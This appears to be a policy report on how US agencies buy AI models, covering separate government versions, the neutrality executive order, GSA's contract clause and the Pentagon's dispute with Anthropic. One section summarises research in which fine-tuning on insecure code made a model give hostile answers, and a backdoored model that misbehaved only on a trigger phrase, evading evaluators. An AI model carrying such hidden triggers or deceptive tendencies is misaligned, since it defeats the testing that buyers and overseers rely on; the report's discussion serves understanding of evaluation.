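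The main drawback is that the developer has to repeat much of the work with every new model. Suppose that adapting and testing a government version costs $5 million and the developer releases four models a year. It would spend $20 million a year, more than the roughly $15 million in annual profit that Anthropic might make on the Pentagon agreement. The developer could skip some releases, but then the government would have an older model than the public. Security approval adds delay too. Anthropic was vetted for 18 months before it was cleared to support classified work, although it does not need to repeat that for each model.

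These costs encourage a developer to put the government's preference into the shared model when other customers are unlikely to object. The federal neutrality rule, for example, calls for truthful answers without an ideological slant. Many private customers want the same thing, at least in principle, so a developer might well decide that one model for everyone is simpler. But it is much less likely to give the public a model that helps with cyberattacks.

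Preferences can also spread without any such decision. If engineers improve a government model's knowledge of a language, they will probably want to use the same training examples in the next commercial model. If they write a test for a government contract and add it to their standard set, scores on that test will start to influence which candidate models they choose. After a few releases, the commercial product may have moved towards the government's preference even though the contract covered only a separate version.

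A developer has the strongest reason to change its product for everyone when an agency buys the commercial version. The one-dollar deals covered products such as ChatGPT Enterprise, so a condition attached to them would apply to software that private companies also use. The developer could still meet the condition with a special system prompt for agencies. If that didn't work, it would have to either build a separate model for government customers who pay almost nothing or change the model it sells to everyone else.

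### Effects on other behaviour

A separate government version can go wrong in ways that neither side intended, because post-training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves elsewhere. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of writing code with security flaws without warning the user. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave none. An extended version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates as high as 50 percent in a more capable model.

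When the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class, the harmful answers almost disappeared. The first copy seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly give people bad code, and to have applied it to other subjects.

Agencies are unlikely to order a model trained to deceive its users, so the 20 percent figure is not a forecast for government versions. The control experiment is more relevant. An agency may want a model that helps with cyberattacks or weapons targeting, and a developer could train it on thousands of examples of such work. Under the same contract clause, the model may learn a narrow exception if the examples make clear that the user is authorised and has a legitimate purpose, or something much broader if the training simply rewards it for doing anything harmful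 that a user asks.

The damage may also be fairly easy to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored a model's normal behaviour. But the developer has to notice the problem first, by testing a government version on many subjects the agency never mentioned. This testing adds to the cost of post-training.

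### Checking the result

A buyer can test a government model but cannot read the model's values from the billions of numbers inside it. The Pentagon's lawyer contrasted this with buying a rifle, which an inspector can take apart. Judge Rita Lin replied that each shipment of drones might also contain hidden software, Parloff reported. The lawyer insisted that AI models are much larger and harder to inspect than hardware or ordinary software.

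Testing can show that a failure is rare, but it cannot easily show that it never happens. Suppose a model fails on a proportion q of requests. The chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − q) to the power n. This equals 5 percent when q is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent. If the agency sends 100,000 requests a day, that still allows for up to 100 failures daily. Model outputs are also partly random, so a prompt that worked in testing may produce a different answer later.

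The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which would not hold for a deliberately hidden behaviour. In another of their experiments, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give its hostile answers only when the request contained a particular phrase. Without the phrase the model seemed normal, and an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed it.

The government's argument against Anthropic moved towards this kind of risk during the lawsuit. On March 17, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with the company, told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed models, he wrote only about the risk from updates. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this shift as evidence that the official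 reasons were a pretext.

The concern about updates is still the better technical argument. The D.C. Circuit had asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, as the law firm Jones Walker noted. Anthropic controls almost everything about a model before delivery but cannot affect it afterward. How much legal weight this control deserves is a separate matter. The majority observed that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). It concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

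The technical worry about hidden restrictions applies to every developer. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train each new version privately and could add a restriction without telling the customer. If the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with one of them, it would have to trust a different company and would still have to test every new model. Anthropic's lawyer also pointed out that a company planning sabotage would have promised the Pentagon whatever it wanted instead of starting a public argument about contract terms.

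A buyer can ask the developer to describe what it has done, but voluntary descriptions tend to lack detail. Kuehnert and colleagues studied a disclosure form with 23 open questions, written by a coalition of state and local governments, and scored 39 completed forms from one to three. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, which they would also do in advertising. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Performance results were missing from 21 forms, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset that a buyer could have tried for itself.

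The study also included interviews with 19 people from vendors and public agencies. Vendors worried about revealing information to competitors, partly because many of the completed forms are public, and some treated the form as marketing. None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees, and their customers were mostly local governments. Frontier developers publish far more about their models, and the Pentagon has its own evaluators, so the problem is probably smaller in large federal contracts than in the study. But even a detailed form describes only the version that existed when the vendor filled it in.

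A federal buyer could also use the contract to require the developer to report privately, with each new version, any training change that affects refusals. The buyer could keep a secret set of test prompts drawn from its own work and run them on the old and new models before switching. This would catch many accidental changes, including refusals like those at the CDC, while the old model was still available. A developer determined to hide a change could still do so.

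## The federal rule on ideological neutrality

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB told agencies how to carry out the order that December, and GSA spent much of 2026 writing a standard contract clause. The clause that took effect in October 2026 requires considerably less than the order seems to. Sellers can meet many of the requirements by providing documents, and it is unclear whether the rule has changed any model.

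### The order and the reasons for it

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets two requirements, which it calls Unbiased AI Principles. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

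Under the neutrality principle, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order's example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

This exception makes the rule much milder, because a federal employee can still ask for a one-sided speech and get one. The order also directs OMB to let sellers satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's ideological judgments, for instance through its system prompt, specifications or test results. A developer could arguably sell the government a model with a political slant if it disclosed the slant.

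The administration presents the rule as a buyer's duty. It argues that Americans will use AI to learn and to follow the news, and that ideology built into a model can distort the information they receive. The order states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work "in the private marketplace", but that as a customer it has a duty to avoid buying models that put ideology ahead of "truthfulness and accuracy".

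The order gives three examples of AI models failing to be ideologically neutral. One changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images of other groups. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

These examples support the truth-seeking principle well. An agency that wants a picture of a Viking has good reason to reject a product that gets it wrong, whatever the developer's motives. The examples support the neutrality principle less well. The order counts the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, so a model could describe research on those subjects accurately and still look ideological to an official. Two of the three examples also involve image generation,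 although the order applies to language models.

### What sellers must disclose

OMB issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memo requires agencies to put the principles into every new solicitation or order for a language model. Where practicable, agencies should also add the principles to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

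Every seller has to provide four things:

- the usage policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to complain about answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

Frontier developers already publish most of this for all their customers, so complying at this level takes them almost no extra work. The small size of most federal AI contracts is therefore less of an obstacle, because a developer can easily send an agency some documents even for a one-dollar deal that would never justify retraining a model.

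An agency that wants more assurance can ask for what OMB calls enhanced transparency. The seller may then have to explain what it did in pre-training and post-training that affects factual accuracy, and how it uses the system prompt to instruct the model on disputed questions. The agency can ask which outputs the filters block and how the developer's testers have tried to provoke biased answers. It can also request the methods and results of bias tests, details of any training that took place abroad, and any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government, which would include American states. A reseller may have to disclose any filters or instructions it added. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

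The memo exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. The exemption covers much of the military and intelligence work for which developers make government models. Agencies also do not have to apply the requirements to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, or to AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. OMB recognises that neutrality matters more for some products than for others. If a tool summarises cybersecurity incidents, for example, an agency will care mainly about accuracy.

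A single biased answer is not supposed to end a contract. OMB tells agencies to make the disclosure requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can terminate the contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The order first gives the seller a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the seller doesn't fix it, it has to pay the cost of removing its product from the agency's systems.

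OMB's use of the word "material" could also make it easier to bring a False Claims Act case against a seller that misdescribed its model. Under the Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment, but the falsehood has to be material.

Hickok (2026) criticised the memo as too lenient because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little about existing contracts. The criticism is fair. Kuehnert and colleagues' study of vendors' disclosure forms found that many lacked basic information about training data and performance. If a vendor writes its own bias test and reports the score, an agency learns something about the model but can't be sure the test covers the questions its staff will ask.

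### GSA's first two drafts

On March 6, 2026, a week after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, GSA released a draft clause for its own contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause went far beyond neutrality. It would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", much like the term the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic. It would also have barred the system from refusing a task because of the seller's or developer's discretionary policies.

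The draft added that sellers did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights to meet the ban on refusals. A developer could remove a restriction from its usage policy or switch off a filter, but the draft did not explain how to prevent refusals that the model had learned in post-training.

GSA put back the reference to DEI that OMB had left out when it restated the order's principles. GSA also dropped the order's exception for judgments that users ask for or can readily see, which made it less clear that a developer could comply through disclosure. The government could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and would not have to show them to the seller.

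After objections from industry, GSA published a second draft on June 17, and its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until August 3. The draft replaced the any-lawful-purpose licence with one that covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Before ending a contract over the principles, the government would have to give the seller written notice, explain the basis for its finding and allow time for a correction. Sellers would not have to reveal trade secrets, source code or weights.

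Both companies and civil liberties groups approved of the removal of the licence. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower version. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that commented jointly with three other groups, considered the removal of the "all lawful purposes" requirement one of the draft's substantial improvements.

But the June draft was stricter about neutrality in one way. It required the model to meet the principles, whereas in March GSA had asked sellers to make "commercial efforts" to meet them. The draft no longer mentioned DEI, but it prohibited sellers from embedding ideological judgments through "training data selection, fine-tuning", system prompts or other methods, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). A promise about training data is hard to limit to one customer because versions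 of a developer's model usually share the same data.

### Objections and replies

GSA received more than 75 comments on the rule. Many companies objected that it was impossible to follow. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called the requirement "infeasible" because language models are probabilistic and nobody can guarantee that their answers are accurate. It added that the word "nonpartisan" is too vague for an engineer to build into a model, and that trying to comply could make a model less accurate. NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban* describes these comments and several experts' views.

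The Business Software Alliance was right about the June wording, because a seller that promised a truthful model would break its promise the first time the model made a factual mistake. But the problem is more with GSA's clause than with the order, which told OMB to account for technical limitations and let developers comply in different ways. Sellers that can't promise a result can still promise to make an effort, as they do in many other contracts.

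Other critics argued that neutrality has no agreed meaning. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on AI policy for the Biden administration, told NOTUS, "There is no such thing as unbiased AI." Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist, asked how a contract could enforce truthfulness when people's politics affect what they believe to be true. She called possible liability under the False Claims Act a "huge penalty" for such a "mushy framework".

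Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, replied that companies understand the requirement perfectly well. He suggested comparing a model's answer with a textbook's. If the model adds context that pushes the reader towards a conclusion, the government has reason to object. This test works for settled facts, such as what the Founding Fathers looked like. It is less helpful when textbooks disagree or when a question is about values. Thayer conceded that the government needed to learn more about how to enforce neutrality.

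Some sellers said the rule held the wrong companies responsible. Palantir, which puts other companies' models into its own products, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for how those models behave and wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, similarly said that its members cannot generally guarantee a model's neutrality. Nvidia, by contrast, worried that the rule would place duties on publishers of free models who have no relationship with the government and may never handle its data. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that some companies might look for ways to sell to agencies outside GSA.

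Civil liberties groups were most concerned about political misuse. Under the June draft, officials could write a test for undefined qualities, decide that a model had failed and end the contract at the seller's expense. EPIC and its partners warned that this could pressure developers to change their models to suit a particular administration. Venkatasubramanian believed the rule was deliberately ambiguous so that officials could use it however they liked. That is speculation about motive, but the rule could be misused whatever its drafters intended, because a later administration could use the same vague wording to impose the opposite politics.

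The administration could answer that sellers are free to keep their private products as they are. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of EPIC's partners, doubted that this would happen, since developers may not want to maintain a separate model for consumers. The Federal Trade Commission also complicated the administration's argument in mid-2026 by proposing a policy statement that warned AI companies they might break consumer protection law by steering their models' answers, even to comply with a state law. In the commission's view, training a model to correct "historical injustices" in factual answers would "abuse consumer trust". That warning applies to the private marketplace, which the order said the government should hesitate to regulate.

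### The clause in force

GSA issued its final wording at the end of September 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that this wording mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgments. The seller must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to give factual answers and to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity".

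| Term | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's duty | "Commercial efforts" to meet both principles | Model must meet both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideological dogmas | Bans them and names DEI | Bans them without naming DEI | Contains no ban |
| Office software with built-in AI | Covers all AI capabilities | Exempts common commercial products | Covers products where the language model is a material feature |
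| Suspension of use | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the product after a breach | Seller pays reasonable costs | Seller pays up to a cap | Seller pays up to 25% of the order's value |

The final clause is easier on sellers than the June draft in most respects, but it covers more office software and lets the government suspend a model at any time. The limit on removal costs greatly reduces sellers' financial risk. On a $1.8 million order, a seller would owe at most $450,000. If GSA added the clause to Google's deal at $0.47 per agency, Google would owe each agency at most about 12 cents. Losing the customer or facing a False Claims Act case would concern a large developer much more.

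GSA also kept some powers from the earlier drafts. It can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". On request, a seller must provide documents and testing methods related to the Unbiased AI Principles, even though the clause no longer lists the principles. The seller must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes the model substantially more biased or less truthful.

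Some of these powers are useful whatever one thinks of the neutrality rule. Zava (2026) recommended in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that private buyers copy the clause's combination of notice of changes, access to a successor model and tests run by the buyer.

Tillipman responded to the shorter neutrality wording with "Hallelujah". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the government should test models for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Anex-Ries thought the final version left less opportunity for political misuse, though an official could still read "objectivity" broadly and pressure a seller. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports these reactions, along with Tillipman's point that GSA was limited in how far it could soften the wording because the executive order remains in force. OMB's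 memo also remains in force, so a seller that signs GSA's softer clause may still find the full principles in an individual agency's order.

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its normal purchasing regulations before completing a formal rule. It remained in force in late November, and the formal rulemaking was still to come. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of long-term contracts, in early November, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Officials can also add it to existing contracts. Tillipman had expected other agencies to use GSA's wording as a template.

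### Whether any model changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of the order. The tests show how the models behaved in late 2025, but they are poor evidence of the rule's effects.

For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. An AI grader, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. It looked for five faults:

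- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side of a question with several legitimate views;
- refusing political questions without good reason.

The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The drop was only 0.03 or 0.04 on the full scale because the older models' scores were already low. All the models did worse on charged questions, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

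The order probably had little to do with this improvement. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about two weeks after Trump signed the order and four months before OMB issued its guidance. Training a new frontier model takes far longer than two weeks. OpenAI may have responded to earlier political criticism, but in its report it describes the work as a way to earn users' trust and does not mention the order.

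Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. For example, one request in a pair might ask for an argument in favour of a Democratic healthcare policy and the other for an argument in favour of a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether they were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. The table shows how often it judged a pair even-handed.

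| Model | Released | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 97% |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Early July 2025 | 96% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 95% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 94% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 89% |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 66% |

The two models with the highest scores came out before the order, and Sonnet 4.5, the newest, scored no higher than Opus 4.1. This suggests that developers could make a model even-handed by this measure without a federal rule. The order could still have affected the scores, because Anthropic ran the test in the autumn and a developer can give an old model a new system prompt at any time. Anthropic tested the Claude models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and found that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

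In the autumn of 2025, after the order, Anthropic updated Claude's system prompt, instructing it to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and represent several perspectives where people disagree. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, writes that this work came amid strong political pressure. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had publicly accused the company of pushing liberal ideology.

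The pressure did not necessarily cause the change. Anthropic had been training its models to discuss politics objectively since early 2024 and had reported bias tests for each new model since February 2025. A correction to Roytburg's article changed its original account of when and why the training began. Anthropic does not attribute the new system prompt to the order, which its post never mentions. The pressure may well have affected the timing of the update or the decision to publish the scores, since the company had a good reason to defend itself in public that November.

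The new prompt also applied only to Anthropic's own apps. Customers with metered access, which can include agencies and contractors, write their own instructions and don't have to follow the company's standards for political answers. An agency that bought Claude this way would get the even-handedness that came from post-training but not the new prompt.

The developers' work may have influenced the rule. A month after Anthropic published its test, OMB's memo gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias evaluation that agencies could ask about. This closely resembles Anthropic's method, though other researchers also use paired questions.

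Both tests also show why critics worry about an undefined standard. GPT-5 was the least biased model in OpenAI's test but came fifth out of six in Anthropic's. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that didn't do what the user asked. For reasons like these, a model could pass its developer's test and fail the government's even if everyone acted in good faith.

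Neither company's test can show whether the rule changed a model. To find out, an independent researcher would have to put the same questions to versions of models from before and after the order, with and without their system prompts. The researcher would also need a comparison group of models whose developers don't sell to the US government, because models might become more even-handed anyway as training methods improve. If the sellers' models improved by six points and the others by five, the rule could account for only about one point, which would be hard to distinguish from random variation between tests.

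## The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, and at the end of February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Other developers accepted the Pentagon's wording, although OpenAI obtained written limits similar to those Anthropic wanted. The dispute changed contracts and who controls safeguards at Google. There is no public evidence that any developer retrained a model because of it.

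### The old limits and the new demand

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's work always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat either limit as a security problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both limits were in force. The Pentagon identified no supply chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026.

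The disagreement began over GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. Officials told Anthropic that it could offer Claude there only if it removed all its restrictions and let the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use the model "for all lawful uses". The blogger thezvi points out in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic was content with its existing contract, so only the Pentagon needed a change.

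Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, exchanged emails and draft contract wording from early December to early March. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was apparently offering some flexibility, but Michael took it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and later gave this as a reason for treating the company as a security risk. His reaction is understandable, since a commander who has to phone a supplier during an operation depends on the supplier's answer. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

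On January 9, Hegseth made the demand a rule for every supplier, in an AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) sent to its senior leaders. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The memo also includes the Pentagon's own version of the neutrality rule, which bans models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful. Hegseth gave officials 90 days to create benchmarks for objectivity.

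Before the memo, Michael could have given one supplier an exception without attracting much attention. The memo made a compromise harder, because an exception for Anthropic would then have contradicted a written order from his superior, and other suppliers could have asked for the same.

Hegseth also wanted new models on military systems within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Thirty days leaves a developer little time to adapt and test a separate government model, so the deadline encourages the Pentagon to buy commercial models, which are more likely to refuse military work, even though Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions.

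### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the request "simple" and "common-sense" and said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the head of a software company.

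Joel Thayer of the think tank AFPI, which filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes this argument. He says a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Once planners rely on a model, a disagreement about what "surveillance" or "autonomous" means could interrupt work that nobody has time to move elsewhere.

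Officials believed they had seen a warning of this. After a US raid in Venezuela, someone at Anthropic contacted Palantir, whose software gave the military access to Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that a Palantir executive took the contact as disapproval of Claude's use in the raid and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had discussed specific operations with the Pentagon or raised concerns with its partners beyond routine technical matters.

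Michael cited what appears to be the same incident in his case against the company. The D.C. Circuit majority treated it as a dispute over whether the contract allowed the operation, and said it left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by contrast, noted that nothing in the record explained the Anthropic employee's concern or showed any attempt to stop the operation. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before the bans, that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael wrote that the contract "clearly permitted" the use. If both sides agreed on that, the incident shows how easily a supplier's question can alarm a military customer, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic tried to exercise a veto.

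### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but it had two limits, each for a different reason. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He did not permanently oppose weapons that do this, and thought they "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

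Amodei argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do so for the whole population. A promise to obey the law therefore gives little protection against this kind of surveillance. In his emails to Michael, he also raised a more technical concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

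The reliability argument is easier to defend. Manufacturers often state what their products cannot safely do, and Anthropic knows more than its customers about how Claude fails. The Pentagon could reply that it has its own evaluators and should decide when a system is ready. The surveillance argument is more open to the Pentagon's objection, because Anthropic was making a political judgment about something it believed to be partly legal. Its best defence is that it was refusing to provide a service, which did not stop the government from doing the work with another company's model, and Amodei offered to help with the switch.

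Anthropic also said that, as far as it knew, the two limits had never affected any government mission. This makes it hard to believe that the Pentagon urgently needed to remove them. But it doesn't rebut the argument about authority, since officials wanted a rule that would cover future missions and every supplier.

### Deadline, bans and designations

By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI for the same terms and considering ending its relationship with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A senior official was confident that OpenAI and Google would agree, though people familiar with the talks told Axios that this was far from certain. On February 23, news came that xAI had accepted the terms for classified systems, so Hegseth could point to a replacement when he met Amodei the next day.

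At the meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have veto power over the Pentagon. He did not call Claude unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, other agencies and anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

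Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory". They make more sense as bargaining, because Anthropic would lose customers under the designation and control of its terms under the Act.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Michael accused him on X that night of having a "God-complex" and wanting to control the US military personally.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out, although Amodei had offered that help the day before. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and banned military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic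 promised to sue in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* and argued that a designation could legally cover only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

Civilian agencies complied within days. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, blocked Claude that same Friday, and GSA removed Anthropic's models from its AI platform. The Treasury and the departments of health and veterans' affairs followed. Staff at most of these agencies lost a tool over terms about weapons and surveillance, which have nothing to do with their work.

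The paperwork came after Hegseth's post. Michael wrote a four-page justification on March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The letter that reached Anthropic on March 4 was much narrower than the post and excluded the company only from purchases involving national security systems. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic under a second law, so the company had to sue in two courts. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

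Negotiations were still under way on the morning of March 4, when Michael emailed Amodei revised contract wording and told him he hoped it would work because "I am running out of time". Two days earlier he had described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". The email suggests that Michael still saw the dispute as one about terms, since a contract clause offers little protection against a supplier that might sabotage its own product. The government could argue, however, that an agreement would have restored its trust in the company.

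Also on March 4, the press published an angry internal post in which Amodei had accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about their new deal. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the post's tone. He offered the Pentagon Claude at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as the transition took. No agreement followed, and Anthropic sued on March 9. The courts have since split, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case was still open in November.

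### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified systems on the day of the bans and published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it kept three red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit systems.

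The weapons clause bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not weaken the limit by changing its policy. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on testing autonomous weapons but not for the policies that require human control.

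OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. Its software runs only in the cloud, and the company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon. Cloud-only delivery would rule out use in a drone that has lost contact with its base. But a weapon with a working data link could in principle receive instructions from a model in a data centre, so OpenAI's ability to run its own filters and monitor use probably matters more than where the model runs.

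On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger wording on surveillance. It prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources, the practice Amodei had described four days earlier. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use the service without a new agreement. Because the new wording covers only intentional surveillance, it would not address Amodei's worry about a model that collects more than its user intended.

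It is strange that the Pentagon accepted these limits from OpenAI three days after punishing Anthropic for insisting on similar ones. One explanation is that OpenAI's limits refer constantly to existing law, so officials could say that the elected government had set them. Another is that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded. OpenAI says the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed more about who could restrict the military than about what the military would do.

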